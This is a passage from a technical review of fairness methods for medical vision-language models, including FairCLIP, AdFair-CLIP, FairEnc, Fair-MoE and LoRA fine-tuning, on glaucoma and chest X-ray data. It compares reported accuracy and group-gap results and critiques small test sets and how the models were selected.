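| Elhabebe and colleagues | Glaucoma | 68.4 → 66.5 | 9.7 → 5.5 | 13.0 → 8.5 |
| Yi and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 83.9 → 85.1 | 4.8 → 3.2 | 15.8 → 9.0 |

Elhabebe and colleagues found that the racial gaps narrowed, but AUC fell by 3.0 points for Asian patients, 0.7 for Black patients and 2.4 for white patients. AUC also fell for every group when the models balanced sex, ethnicity or language. For language, the difference in equalized odds (DEOdds) also rose from 14 to 20 points.

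Plain CLIP's AUC was similar in the three glaucoma studies, ranging from 67.8% to 70.1%, but FairCLIP's was higher in the original study than in the other two. Across the four attributes, FairCLIP's AUC was 69.3% to 70.2% in the original study, 64.2% to 66.3% in the replication and 63.5% to 66.5% in the tests by Elhabebe and colleagues. All three studies used the same test patients, so the difference must come from how the teams trained and selected their models, or from chance variation between runs. Choosing models by their test-set results could explain part of it if FairCLIP's results varied more during training than plain CLIP's.

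The result from Elhabebe and colleagues agrees with the replication, but it is weaker evidence because teams that propose a rival method have less reason to tune FairCLIP carefully. On the glaucoma data, the best-supported conclusion is that FairCLIP does not reliably improve diagnosis and may make it worse.

The loss may come mostly from how scans are matched to the diagnostic texts. When Elhabebe and colleagues used linear probes, which do not need the text encoder, FairCLIP's AUC was within 1 point of plain CLIP's for all four attributes. The gaps did not improve consistently, though. DPD rose from 7.6 to 10.2 points for race and from 7.1 to 15.7 for language. With probes on their eye photographs from Egypt, both models had an AUC of 75.1%, but FairCLIP's DEOdds was higher for both sex (4.9 points against 3.3) and age (14.6 against 9.7).

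The results for patients who prefer Spanish are too noisy to show whether FairCLIP helps them. FairCLIP raised their AUC by 6.5 points in the original study, but lowered it by 11.9 points in the replication and by 3.2 points in tests by Elhabebe and colleagues. Only about 34 test patients prefer Spanish. If half of them are ill, moving one ill patient from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUC by 6 points.

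The chest X-ray study is the only independent one in which FairCLIP improved both accuracy and fairness. Yi and colleagues trained the models on CheXpert Plus, which adds radiology reports to CheXpert, and tested them on 450 images balanced by race and sex, with 90 for each of five diseases. Using FairCLIP to balance race raised the share of correct diagnoses from 57.8% to 60.9%, or 14 more images. Using it to balance sex raised AUC by 0.5 points and lowered DPD from 5.3 to 3.1 points. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so they had no obvious reason to favour FairCLIP.

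But the test set is small. If the images are evenly split, each racial group has 30 for each disease, so one image changes a true-positive rate by 3.3 points. If the 6.8-point fall in DEOdds for race comes from a single disease, it could then amount to two images. Yi and colleagues report spreads between runs of 0.22 to 5.18 points but do not say which results had the larger spreads, so it is unclear whether the 1.2-point AUC gain exceeds the noise. They also used different encoders from the glaucoma studies and may have used a different weight for FairCLIP's penalty, which they do not state. Either difference might explain why the method did better than in those studies.

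The improvement was also smaller when the training X-rays came from another hospital. Yi and colleagues averaged FairCLIP's percentage reductions in five measures of unfairness. For race, the average was 34% when they trained the model on CheXpert Plus and used zero-shot classification, but 14% when they trained the encoders on MIMIC-CXR and then fitted a linear classifier to a tenth of the labelled CheXpert Plus images. In the second setting, DPD for race fell only from 6.3 to 6.0 points.

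## Can demographic information be trained out of the encoders?

FairCLIP adjusts match scores, but the encoders can still represent a patient's race or sex. Two later methods, AdFair-CLIP (2025) and FairEnc (2026), try to remove that information from the encoders themselves. In their developers' tests, both narrowed most gaps between groups and raised AUC on the main test data. But neither paper checks whether the information is gone. When researchers have checked similar methods, a newly trained classifier could usually still recover the demographic information.

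### Training against a discriminator

AdFair-CLIP, which Yi and colleagues developed for chest X-rays, adds a third network to the image and text encoders. This network, the discriminator, receives 2,048 numbers from the image encoder and 768 from the text encoder, and predicts the patient's race or sex from them. The discriminator learns to predict better, while the encoders learn to match scans with reports and to make its predictions worse. With $E$ for the encoders and $D$ for the discriminator, the objective is

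$$
\min_{E}\ \max_{D}\ \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(E)-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}(E,D)
$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}$ is high when the discriminator predicts badly, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Because of the minus sign, the discriminator maximises the expression by lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}$, while the encoders minimise the expression partly by raising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}$.

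Most patients in the training data are white, so a discriminator could do well by calling nearly everyone white. The encoders would then have little reason to hide what distinguishes the smaller groups. To prevent this, each patient's term has a weight of one over the number of patients from the same group in the batch:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_{a_k}}\log p_D(a_k)
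$$

Here $a_k$ is the group of patient $k$, $n_{a_k}$ is the size of that group in the batch, and $p_D(a_k)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct group. In a batch of 36 with 28 white, 5 Black and 3 Asian patients, each Asian patient has more than nine times the weight of each white patient, and the three groups have equal total weight.

### AdFair-CLIP's results on 450 X-rays

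Yi and colleagues tested their models on the same 450 CheXpert Plus images that they used for FairCLIP. Each cell gives the result for plain CLIP and then for AdFair-CLIP. AUC is in percent and the gaps are in percentage points:

| Test | Attribute | AUC | DPD | DEOdds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, trained on CheXpert Plus | Race | 83.9 → 85.1 | 4.8 → 1.9 | 15.8 → 6.0 |
| Zero-shot, trained on CheXpert Plus | Sex | 83.9 → 84.6 | 5.3 → 2.8 | 11.6 → 8.7 |
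| Linear probe, trained on CheXpert Plus | Race | 86.0 → 86.4 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 16.1 → 8.7 |
| Linear probe, trained on CheXpert Plus | Sex | 86.0 → 86.3 | 6.1 → 2.2 | 7.0 → 5.1 |
| Linear probe, encoders trained on MIMIC-CXR | Race | 85.0 → 86.2 | 6.3 → 3.7 | 11.7 → 8.2 |
| Linear probe, encoders trained on MIMIC-CXR | Sex | 85.0 → 85.5 | 6.9 → 3.3 | 10.6 → 9.0 |

Every gap narrowed, and AUC rose slightly each time. The improvement was smaller when the encoders were trained on the other hospital's data. For race, the average reduction across five measures of unfairness was 54% in the zero-shot test and 32% with encoders trained on MIMIC-CXR.

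The test set is too small to establish that AdFair-CLIP reduced racial bias. Suppose a model is equally accurate for all three races, diagnoses 58% of images correctly, as plain CLIP did, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four diseases. If each race has 30 images of each disease, chance alone would give this model a DPD of about 5 points and a DEOdds of about 15 for a typical disease. Plain CLIP's gaps were about the same, at 4.8 and 15.8. There may have been little racial bias to remove in this test, and AdFair-CLIP's smaller gaps may be due to chance.

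For sex, the same calculation gives about 3 and 9 points. Plain CLIP's zero-shot gaps were somewhat larger than these values and AdFair-CLIP's were about the same size, so a real improvement is more plausible here.

Yi and colleagues also trained a version whose discriminator received only the image features. Its zero-shot DEOdds for race was 8.2 points, compared with 6.0 for the full method. They conclude that matching images with text can encode sensitive information even when the reports don't mention it. But for sex the two versions differed by only 0.1 points, and the image-only version achieved most of the reduction for race.

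The same tests also show that smaller gaps are poor evidence that an encoder has lost demographic information. DebiasCLIP, an earlier method, reduced DPD for race to 2.4 points and DEOdds to 9.7, even though it leaves the image encoder frozen and changes only the similarity scores. The image features therefore contained as much information about race as before.

It would be hard for other teams to check AdFair-CLIP directly, because Yi and colleagues list no code repository in the conference record.

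### Rewriting the notes

FairEnc also uses discriminators, but it starts with the text. Elhabebe and colleagues had Qwen, a language model, rewrite every note in the glaucoma dataset. One version leaves out race, sex, ethnicity, language and age. Five others add randomly chosen demographic details to that neutral version.

For example, one original note describes a 28-year-old white, non-Hispanic woman without a glaucoma diagnosis. The neutral version mentions only that the patient has no glaucoma diagnosis. One of the random versions describes the patient as a 58-year-old, non-Hispanic Spanish speaker. The paper does not report how often the rewriting left a demographic detail in place or changed a medical one.

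At each training step, the program picks two versions of each patient's note and matches the first with the scan. The first version is the neutral one half the time and a random one otherwise. This removes the incentive described earlier for recognising a patient's sex from the scan, because knowing the real sex doesn't help to find the right note when the sex in the note is random.

A contrastive loss then pulls together the embeddings of the two versions of a note and pushes them away from those of other patients' notes. The two versions differ mainly in their demographic details, so the text encoder can lower this loss by ignoring those details. As in CLIP, the loss also pushes apart notes from patients with the same diagnosis.

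### Estimating mutual information with a dictionary

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing, such as an image's features, reduces uncertainty about another, such as the patient's race. It is zero when the two are independent. Mutual information is hard to calculate for long lists of continuous numbers, so FairEnc first simplifies the image features. FairEnc learns a dictionary of 64 typical feature vectors and describes each image by 64 weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for the vectors closest to the image's features.

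Averaging the weights over a batch gives $\bar w$, and averaging them over the patients in group $a$ gives $\bar w_a$. The penalty for one attribute is

$$
\hat I = H(\bar w)-\sum_a p(a)\,H(\bar w_a),\qquad H(w)=-\sum_{c=1}^{64} w_c\log w_c
$$

where $p(a)$ is the group's share of the batch. The entropy $H$ is high when the weights are spread evenly. Suppose there are only two dictionary vectors and two groups of equal size. If the average weights are (0.8, 0.2) in one group and (0.2, 0.8) in the other, the overall average is (0.5, 0.5) and the penalty is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. If both groups average (0.5, 0.5), it is zero.

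The penalty can be zero even if the features reveal the group. Suppose everyone in one group has weights of (0.5, 0.5), while half the other group has (1, 0) and half has (0, 1). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty is zero, but a classifier could identify every patient's group by checking whether the two weights are equal.

In general, the simplified description can't contain more information about the group than the full features, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true mutual information. Elhabebe and colleagues also object to other estimators for this reason, because lowering a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the true value falls. They compared their estimator with CLUB, which is designed to give an upper bound. Theirs had smaller average gaps (a DEOdds of 8.7 points against 11.8), but CLUB's result varied by 6.5 points between runs.

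The last part is a discriminator network with a separate output for each of the four attributes: race, sex, ethnicity and language. It receives only image features. Unlike AdFair-CLIP's, its loss has no weights for group size, so for language it can do well by nearly always predicting English. With the published weights, the full loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{FairEnc}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+10\,\mathcal{L}'_{\text{CLIP}}+0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{dict}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}
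$$

$\mathcal{L}'_{\text{CLIP}}$ matches notes with images rebuilt from the dictionary, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ compares the two versions of each note. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dict}}$ keeps the dictionary close to the real features, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}$ sums the mutual-information penalties for the four attributes.

*FairLLaVA* applies a mutual-information penalty to generative models. It reports better equity-scaled scores than existing medical models, including MedGemma and CheXagent, on two collections of chest X-ray reports and one set of questions about skin images.

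### FairEnc on the glaucoma data

In zero-shot classification, a single FairEnc model had an AUC of 74.0%, compared with 68.4% for plain CLIP. With three runs of each, a standard t-test gives a P value of about 0.04, or about 0.08 if it allows for the larger spread between FairEnc's runs. The gaps, again with plain CLIP first, were:

| Attribute | DPD | DEOdds | Lowest group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
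| Race | 9.7 → 3.2 | 13.0 → 7.0 | 67.0 → 73.4 |
| Sex | 3.5 → 2.1 | 8.2 → 5.3 | 65.4 → 71.3 |
| Ethnicity | 5.3 → 7.3 | 6.9 → 11.0 | 62.2 → 65.1 |
| Language | 10.1 → 7.9 | 14.0 → 11.6 | 56.3 → 61.7 |

AUC rose in every group, so there was no levelling down. But Hispanic patients gained 2.9 points and non-Hispanic patients 5.7, which widened the difference between them from 6.5 to 9.2 points. The difference between women and men hardly changed (6.9 points before and 6.2 after).

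The benefit was smaller with a linear probe, which does not use the text encoder. FairEnc's AUC was 75.6%, compared with 73.7% for plain CLIP. DEOdds for race fell from 14.0 to 6.7 points, but DPD and DEOdds for sex both rose slightly. The zero-shot gain may therefore come more from a better match between scans and diagnostic texts than from better image features.

### Which parts of FairEnc matter?

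Elhabebe and colleagues removed parts of the method and averaged the gaps over the four attributes. The first row gives the same averages for plain CLIP, calculated from their main results:

| Parts used | Average DPD | Average DEOdds | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain CLIP) | 7.1 | 10.5 | 68.4% |
| Text loss | 9.9 | 14.8 | 70.7% |
| Mutual information | 9.4 | 15.0 | 73.1% |
| Discriminators | 8.6 | 13.6 | 70.3% |
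| Text loss and mutual information | 6.4 | 10.3 | 73.9% |
| Text loss and discriminators | 7.0 | 14.1 | 75.0% |
| Mutual information and discriminators | 7.8 | 12.7 | 72.9% |
| All three | 5.1 | 8.7 | 74.0% |

Each part on its own left larger gaps than plain CLIP did. Elhabebe and colleagues conclude that the parts complement one another, but the differences are often smaller than the variation between runs. For example, adding the discriminators to the other two parts lowered DEOdds by 1.6 points, while results varied by more than 2 points between runs.

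The experiments also do not show whether rewriting the notes would help without the other changes, because none trained plain CLIP on the rewritten notes. The closest test always matched scans with the neutral note and kept the rest of the method. It had an AUC of 69.0% and an average DPD of 10.0 points, so leaving out demographic details was not enough to narrow the gaps.

Small changes in the settings had large effects. Halving or doubling any of the three main loss weights raised average DPD from 5.1 points to between 6.9 and 10.7. AUC was 75.0%, 68.6%, 74.0% and 71.0% with discriminator loss weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the weight.

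The published settings had the smallest DPD in all of these comparisons, which used the test patients. Elhabebe and colleagues say they chose the weights during validation, but they also cite the test results to justify the choice. As with FairCLIP, this may exaggerate the benefit.

FairEnc's AUC also depended on which attributes it targeted. AUC was 73.3% for race alone and 70.2% for language alone, but only 61.9% for the two together. Targeting sex and ethnicity together gave 73.6%. Elhabebe and colleagues suggest that race and language interfere with each other because glaucoma rates differ across racial and language groups, while the rates are fairly even by sex and ethnicity. However, the full model also includes race and language, and it did as well as any of these.

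Failed training runs are another possible explanation. The AUC for race and language varied by 10 points between runs, which would fit two runs at about 68% and one at 50%, no better than guessing. If the method sometimes fails like this, it would take many more than three runs to learn which combinations work.

### FairEnc on eye photographs from Egypt

FairFundus, a private dataset that Elhabebe and colleagues introduced with FairEnc, contains 1,158 colour eye photographs with notes from 656 patients in Egypt. The glaucoma model had been trained on laser scans, which look so different from these photographs that the researchers considered zero-shot diagnosis infeasible. They cropped the photographs, converted them to greyscale and fitted a linear probe to each model's features.

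FairEnc had the smallest gaps of the six models. Its DPD was 1.1 points for sex and 1.9 for age, compared with 2.2 and 4.2 for plain CLIP. Its DEOdds was 2.5 for sex and 6.5 for age, compared with 3.3 and 9.7. But its AUC was also lower, at 71.7% compared with 75.1% for plain CLIP. AUC was lower for both sexes and all three age bands, with the largest drop in patients under 30, from 81.0% to 73.5%.

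The smaller gaps may be a side effect of lower accuracy. FairMoE, a rival method that uses several specialised sub-networks, had almost the same AUC as FairEnc (71.6%) and the second-smallest gaps on every measure. The other four models had AUCs of 74% to 75% and larger gaps. The differences by sex are also very small. In a dataset of this size, a model with no real difference between women and men would typically show a DPD of about 2 points by chance.

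FairEnc's image penalties did not cover age, but the rewritten notes removed or randomised it. Elhabebe and colleagues are therefore only partly right to present the result for age as evidence that FairEnc's fairness extends to an attribute it was not trained on.

### Can a new classifier still recover the group?

Neither Yi and colleagues nor Elhabebe and colleagues report this test. The linear probes in both papers predict disease, not race or sex. Good results against the discriminator used in training can't replace the test, because the encoders may have learned to defeat only that network.

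Suppose one feature is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the discriminator has learned this rule. If the encoder swaps the signs, the discriminator will be wrong about everyone. But the feature still separates women from men perfectly, and a new classifier would quickly learn the reversed rule. In practice the discriminator keeps learning, but it can lag behind the encoders or be too simple to detect the demographic information that remains.

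A proper check would freeze the finished encoders, train several new classifiers to predict each attribute, and compare their AUCs with those for plain CLIP. Plotting the embeddings is not enough, because Sourget and colleagues could predict sensitive attributes from the embeddings of chest X-ray models even though standard two-dimensional plots showed no pattern related to those attributes.

Demographic information is known to be hard to remove from text models. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), a classifier recovered race from an ordinary encoder of tweets with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. After the encoder was trained against five discriminators, accuracy was still 63.8%.

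Adversarial training removed very little information about sex from chest X-ray classifiers. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CheXpert against a discriminator for sex. New classifiers could still identify sex with an AUC of about 95%, compared with 96% to 98% after ordinary training. Yet DEOdds between the sexes was only 3 to 4 points with the standard version of the method, so someone who measured only the gaps could easily have concluded that the training had removed the information.

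Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found a similar mismatch without retraining the encoders. They edited the CheXpert embeddings of BiomedCLIP, a contrastive model, to remove the information about sex, race and age that a linear model could use. A small neural network could still identify sex from the edited embeddings, with an AUC of 79%, down from 91%. But the difference in underdiagnosis between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points, while diagnostic AUC fell by about 2 points. With Rad-DINO, the network's AUC for sex was still 99%, and the difference in underdiagnosis between the same age groups fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Removing only the information that a linear model can use can therefore change error rates, even if a neural network can still identify the group.

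Some reports are more positive. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) reports that adversarial training removed sex and age from the embeddings of 3D CT scans while preserving predictions of lung cancer risk, but it did not test race. Parikh and colleagues tried 51 settings of various methods on a task of detecting fluid in the lungs, with some success. The settings that brought a new classifier's AUC for predicting sex close to 50% generally lowered diagnostic AUC from 84% to between 75% and 83%.

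Diagnostic performance fell much less when less of the demographic information was removed. Parikh and colleagues used fair normalising flows to make the features of women and men more alike within the ill and healthy groups separately. The AUC for identifying sex fell from 98% to about 60%, while diagnostic AUC fell by about half a point. Unlike AdFair-CLIP and FairEnc, this version needs a diagnosis for every training patient.

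## Can reweighting patients or retraining a small part of the model help?

AdFair-CLIP and FairEnc retrain both encoders with extra penalties. Other methods change how much each patient or each part of the model counts during training, or freeze most of the model and train a small addition to it. In their developers' tests, several of these methods raised accuracy and narrowed some gaps between groups, but other gaps widened. Some of the results come from a single training run. The improvements can also depend on very few patients. In one glaucoma study, a 69% reduction in the accuracy gap came from two fewer correct diagnoses among Hispanic patients.

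### How extra weight helps a small group

Suppose a training set has 980 patients in group A and 20 in group B. The ordinary loss is the average over all 1,000, so group B has 2% of the total weight. If the average loss is 0.4 in group A and 0.9 in group B, the overall loss is 0.41. Weighting each patient by one over the size of their group gives the two groups equal influence:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_B
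$$

The loss is now 0.65, and each patient in group B counts 49 times as much as a patient in group A. A change to the model that lowers group B's loss by 0.2 and raises group A's by 0.01 would raise the ordinary loss by 0.006 but lower the weighted loss by 0.095. Training would therefore favour this change only when it uses the weighted loss.

The weights also magnify errors. If a wrong label adds 2 to the loss of one patient in group B, the ordinary loss rises by 0.002 and the weighted loss by 0.05. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted patients whose average would be as noisy as the weighted one:

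$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}
$$

With weights of 1 and 49, the effective number of patients is 1,960² divided by 49,000, or about 78 instead of 1,000. Capping the weights is a compromise. If each patient's weight is 1,000 divided by the size of their group, capped at 10, group B has 17% of the total weight and the effective number of patients is 477.

Reweighting cannot add information about patients who are not in the data. A large network can also memorise a group of 20 patients, which lowers the loss on those patients without helping new patients from the same group.

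### Bad notes or hard patients?

Robust FairCLIP, the method in *Robust Fairness Vision-Language Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, gives some scan-note pairs less weight. A faulty summary of a clinical note could teach the model to match a scan with the wrong description. The program therefore looks for batches with an unusual CLIP loss. It averages each batch's loss over earlier passes through the data, then computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these averages. A batch whose current loss $\ell$ is within three standard deviations of the mean keeps its full weight. Otherwise its weight is

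$$
w = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)
$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.1, a batch just outside the limits has a weight of 0.04.

This is a crude way to find faulty summaries. One bad summary will usually go unnoticed in a batch of 32 pairs. If the losses were stable and followed a normal distribution, only about six of the 2,190 batches in ten passes would fall outside the limits. But losses usually fall during training, so ordinary batches could drop below the lower limit and lose most of their weight just because the model has improved.

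On the glaucoma data, Robust FairCLIP had an AUC of 70.8%, compared with 67.6% for FairCLIP and 63.7% for plain CLIP. Its DEOdds was smaller than plain CLIP's for race but larger for the other three attributes:

| Attribute | Plain CLIP | FairCLIP | Robust FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20.8 | 17.8 | 11.2 |
| Sex | 3.3 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Ethnicity | 5.0 | 8.9 | 14.0 |
| Language | 13.3 | 16.3 | 23.8 |

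AUC rose by 7.4 points for non-Hispanic patients but stayed at 56.6% for Hispanic patients. The overall AUC is identical for all four attributes, so these figures probably come from a single model. If that model's fairness penalty targeted race, that would explain why only the results for race improved. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied between runs.

A version built on BLIP2 raised AUC from 80.0% to 82.0% and cut the difference in equalized odds (DEOdds) for ethnicity from 29.3 to 15.4 points, but the demographic parity difference (DPD) rose for race, sex and language.

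Akash, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in VLMs for Glaucoma Detection Without Protected Attribute Supervision*, treat a very high loss as a sign that the model serves a patient badly, whereas Robust FairCLIP treats it as a sign of a bad note. Either problem can produce a high loss, so the loss alone isn't enough to tell which one is present.

Their method uses no group labels. It finds the pairs in a batch with the highest CLIP loss and computes the gradient of their average loss, which gives the direction in which the image encoder would have to change to help them. It also gives the encoder a second task, which is to recognise two altered copies of the same photograph as a match. Each photograph's weight in this second task depends on how well its own gradient agrees with that of the hardest pairs. With $g$ for the gradient of the hardest pairs and $g_m$ for that of photograph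 $m$,

$$
w_m = \frac{\max(0,\ g\cdot g_m)}{\sum_j \max(0,\ g\cdot g_j)}
$$

For example, suppose $g$ is (1, 2) and three photographs have gradients of (2, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, −1). The dot products are 4, 1 and −3, so the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

The results below compare plain CLIP with the new method. The error gap adds the largest gap in true-positive rate to the largest gap in false-positive rate, so it is not comparable with DEOdds, which is only the larger of the two.

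| Attribute | Error gap | AUC, largest group | AUC, a smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 24.0 → 36.4 | White: 68.0 → 66.4 | Black: 66.0 → 67.3 |
| Sex | 5.2 → 11.5 | Women: 66.9 → 64.1 | Men: 70.0 → 70.9 |
| Ethnicity | 17.1 → 3.5 | Non-Hispanic: 68.7 → 67.2 | Hispanic: 57.9 → 63.1 |
| Language | 22.3 → 16.0 | English: 68.4 → 66.7 | Spanish: 58.2 → 70.2 |
| Age | 27.7 → 16.2 | Older: 71.0 → 68.4 | Younger: 53.8 → 54.6 |

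The method seems to shift accuracy from large groups to small ones, whether or not the small group was worse off. Women are the majority in these data and already had the lower AUC, yet they lost almost 3 points. The gains for Hispanic and Spanish-speaking patients are large, but they come from one run with about 80 Hispanic and 34 Spanish-speaking test patients.

The age result for plain CLIP is useful by itself because Luo and colleagues had not reported accuracy by age. The younger group makes up 23% of the dataset, or about 460 test patients, so the 17-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

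Akash and colleagues also conclude that their method matches or beats FairCLIP on most measures. But the ten AUCs they list for FairCLIP by race, sex, ethnicity and language are the same as plain CLIP's after rounding, so the comparison is unreliable. The paper's abstract also describes the method as sorting patients into clusters, but the derivation contains no clustering.

### Dividing the work between experts

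A mixture-of-experts model contains several small networks, called experts, and a gate that decides how much each one contributes. In the image classifier of *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* (2026), for example, the gate and the experts all receive the same image features $x$. With $E_b$ for expert $b$ and $g_b$ for its weight, the output is

$$
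\text{output}(x) = \sum_b g_b(x)\,E_b(x)
$$

If two experts give a patient scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and the gate assigns them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined score is 0.75.

*Fair-MoE* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds experts to both of CLIP's encoders. One set processes small patches of the image or pieces of the text. Each expert accepts only a limited number of these, so those with low weights drop out. A second set processes the resulting embedding. The design is meant to filter out biased information, but the gate that assigns the weights has no direct way to detect it.

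The loss combines FairCLIP's Sinkhorn penalty with a new penalty on the gate's weights:

$$
\sum_a \sum_b \left(\text{Var}(g_b) - \text{Var}(g_b \mid a)\right)^2
$$

This penalty compares how much each expert's weight varies within group $a$ and among all patients. If every patient belongs to one of the groups, the penalty can be zero only if the average weights also match across groups, because differences between group averages add to the overall variance. But using each expert equally across groups does not make it equally accurate for all of them.

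The results for plain CLIP and then Fair-MoE, with the spread between runs, were:

| Attribute | AUC, smaller model | DEOdds, smaller model | AUC, larger model | DEOdds, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 67.7 ± 3.1 → 71.9 ± 0.9 | 18.5 ± 5.1 → 7.4 ± 3.0 | 70.6 ± 3.0 → 73.9 ± 1.0 | 15.1 ± 2.7 → 4.3 ± 0.8 |
| Sex | 67.7 ± 3.1 → 72.0 ± 1.2 | 7.5 ± 4.8 → 3.5 ± 0.9 | 70.6 ± 3.0 → 75.0 ± 2.9 | 7.6 ± 3.5 → 7.3 ± 2.6 |
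| Ethnicity | 70.6 ± 0.9 → 69.8 ± 0.5 | 14.8 ± 3.0 → 8.4 ± 2.8 | 69.4 ± 1.0 → 72.8 ± 2.5 | 9.1 ± 0.7 → 13.9 ± 5.9 |
| Language | 67.7 ± 3.1 → 73.9 ± 1.6 | 16.4 ± 9.6 → 12.3 ± 2.7 | 69.4 ± 1.0 → 71.4 ± 2.1 | 20.2 ± 6.1 → 23.6 ± 14.4 |

The improvement is clearest for race, where DEOdds fell in both models by more than the spread. But DEOdds rose for ethnicity and language with the larger model.

For the smaller model, plain CLIP's AUC is 67.7% in three rows and 70.6% in the fourth, but it should be the same in every row because CLIP's training doesn't depend on the attribute. Measured against 70.6%, Fair-MoE's AUC gain for race would be 1.3 points instead of 4.2.

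The tests of individual components also seem to favour the full method. For ethnicity, the smaller Fair-MoE model has an equity-scaled AUC of 70.7% in these tests but averages 65.2% in the main results. The component tests may therefore compare an unusually good run of the full method with ordinary runs of the reduced versions.

When Elhabebe and colleagues ran Robust FairCLIP and Fair-MoE three times each, neither had a higher AUC than plain CLIP or clearly smaller racial gaps.

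### Low-rank adaptation

Retraining every parameter of a model with billions of them is expensive, and the model may memorise a small medical dataset. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters frozen and learns a small correction. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$, LoRA changes the output to

$$
h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx
$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them to the size of the output. The factor $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and only $A$ and $B$ change during training. If $W_0$ is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, it contains a million numbers, whereas $A$ and $B$ with $r = 32$ contain 64,000 in total.

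In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied LoRA to Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose generative model with 8.3 billion parameters. They replaced its text output with a classifier and trained 0.24% of the parameters on 7,000 eye images. They argue that the low rank of LoRA's weight changes favours signs of disease that all groups share, because group-specific features would need a higher rank. But if the model already represents sex along one direction, a rank-1 change is enough to add a fixed amount to every woman's score.

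### A penalty on the largest accuracy gap

Gu and colleagues wanted to penalise the largest difference in accuracy between groups. Accuracy itself is unsuitable for this, because a tiny change in the model usually leaves the number of correct diagnoses the same, so there is no gradient to follow. They instead used $q_a$, the average probability that the model gives to the correct diagnosis in group $a$:

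$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda\left(\max_a q_a - \min_a q_a\right)
$$

If three groups have averages of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.52 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.04. Its gradient raises the probabilities in the worst-served group and lowers them in the best-served group, so it directly encourages levelling down, although the diagnostic loss opposes this.

The small batches may also limit the penalty's effect. Each batch has two patients, and 90% of patients are non-Hispanic, so 82% of batches contain only one ethnic category. If the program computes the penalty for each batch separately, those batches have no gap to penalise.

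The researchers also tried reweighting with a cap of 10, and a combination of the two methods. The percentages they report for 2,000 test patients correspond to these numbers of correct diagnoses:

| Method | Non-Hispanic (1,816) | Hispanic (76) | Unknown ethnicity (108) | Overall accuracy | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA only | 970 | 43 | 57 | 53.5% | 3.8 points |
| With the penalty, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 971 | 44 | 56 | 53.6% | 6.0 points |
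| With reweighting | 965 | 41 | 57 | 53.2% | 1.2 points |
| With both | 969 | 43 | 57 | 53.5% | 3.8 points |

Reweighting reduced the gap by 69% because the model correctly diagnosed two fewer Hispanic patients, the group that had the highest accuracy to begin with. Gu and colleagues present reweighting as the best method because of this reduction. With the penalty, the gap grew because the model correctly diagnosed one more Hispanic patient and one fewer patient of unknown ethnicity. The sampling error for a group of 76 is nearly 6 points, so none of these changes shows whether a method works.

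Each model was trained only once, and all performed close to chance. At that accuracy, a small gap between groups is weak evidence of fairness.

Accuracy parity is also a weak goal because it can hide unequal underdiagnosis, as the earlier example of groups A and B showed. If the true-positive rate is 80% and the false-positive rate is 20% in both groups, accuracy is 80% in both, however common the disease is. Gu and colleagues therefore use a wrong example when they object that equalized odds allows large accuracy gaps.

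### Separate prompts for disease and group

Another way to adapt a frozen model is to learn a prompt, a short series of vectors added to an encoder's input. In *Toward Robust Medical Fairness*, Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this approach in DualFairVL, which trains 3.6 million parameters and leaves CLIP's roughly 150 million frozen. DualFairVL has one branch for the disease and another for the patient's group, each with its own image prompts.

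DualFairVL first removes some of the group information from the text embedding of the disease. With $z_d$ for the embedding of a text naming the disease and $z_g$ for one naming the group, it computes

$$
\hat z_d = z_d - \frac{z_g\cdot z_d}{\lVert z_g\rVert^2+\alpha}\,z_g
$$

If $\alpha$ were zero, the formula would remove the entire component of $z_d$ in the direction of $z_g$. Xia and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 60 to avoid removing useful medical information. The fraction removed then depends on the length of $z_g$. It is half if the squared length is 60, but less than 2% if the length is 1.

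The text embeddings then help to create image prompts for each patient. The full loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{disease}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}}
$$

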